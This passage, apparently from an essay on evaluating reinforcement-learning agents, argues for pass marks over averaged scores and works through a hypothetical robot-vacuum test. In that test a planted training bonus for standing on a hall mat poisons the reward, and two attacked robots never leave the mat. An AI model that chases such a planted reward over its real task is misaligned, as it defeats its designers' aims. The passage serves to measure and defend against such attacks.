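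A better argument for aggregates is that people need to make a decision, but pass marks can produce one too. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. However, if the pass mark is 95%, an agent that scores 94.9% fails and one that scores 95.1% passes, although the difference may be noise. The more pass marks there are, the more often a good agent fails one by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will fail at least one 26% of the time. Larger samples reduce this problem without lowering the standard.

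The two methods also work well together. Designers can set pass marks for whatever they are unwilling to trade away, then rank the agents that pass by a single measure such as true return, much as safe reinforcement learning maximises reward within safety constraints. Under this rule, a high return could not compensate for agent X's 60% compliance.

### A sample report

A hypothetical test of the robot vacuum shows what such a report might contain. Before training, the evaluator writes down the attack (a bonus for standing on the hall mat), its budget, the number of runs, the measures and the pass marks. The evaluator then trains 20 robots without the attack and 20 with it, and tests each in 500 episodes, using the original reward and a separate sensor on the nursery door. Eighteen of the attacked robots clean as well as the unattacked ones, and two never leave the mat.

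| Measure | Pass mark under attack | Unattacked robots | Attacked robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return, mean of all runs | at least 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 | Pass |
| True return, mean of worst four runs | at least 8.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 | Fail |
| Task success rate | at least 85% | 97% | 87% | Pass |
| Episodes that reach the time limit | at most 15% | 3% | 13% | Pass |
| Episodes with a nursery entry, worst run | at most 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Pass |
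| Attack success rate | at most 5% | 0% | 10% | Fail |

The training method fails the test, but an equal-weight average of success and compliance would have fallen only from 98% to 94%, and the interquartile mean of true return would not have changed.

The plan also has to state whether the estimate or the weaker end of its interval must meet the threshold. The mean return of 8.8 passes, but its bootstrap interval runs from about 7.4 to 9.8, so it would fail as well under the stricter rule. Listing all 20 returns beneath the table takes one line and shows that the loss comes from two useless robots rather than 20 slightly worse ones.
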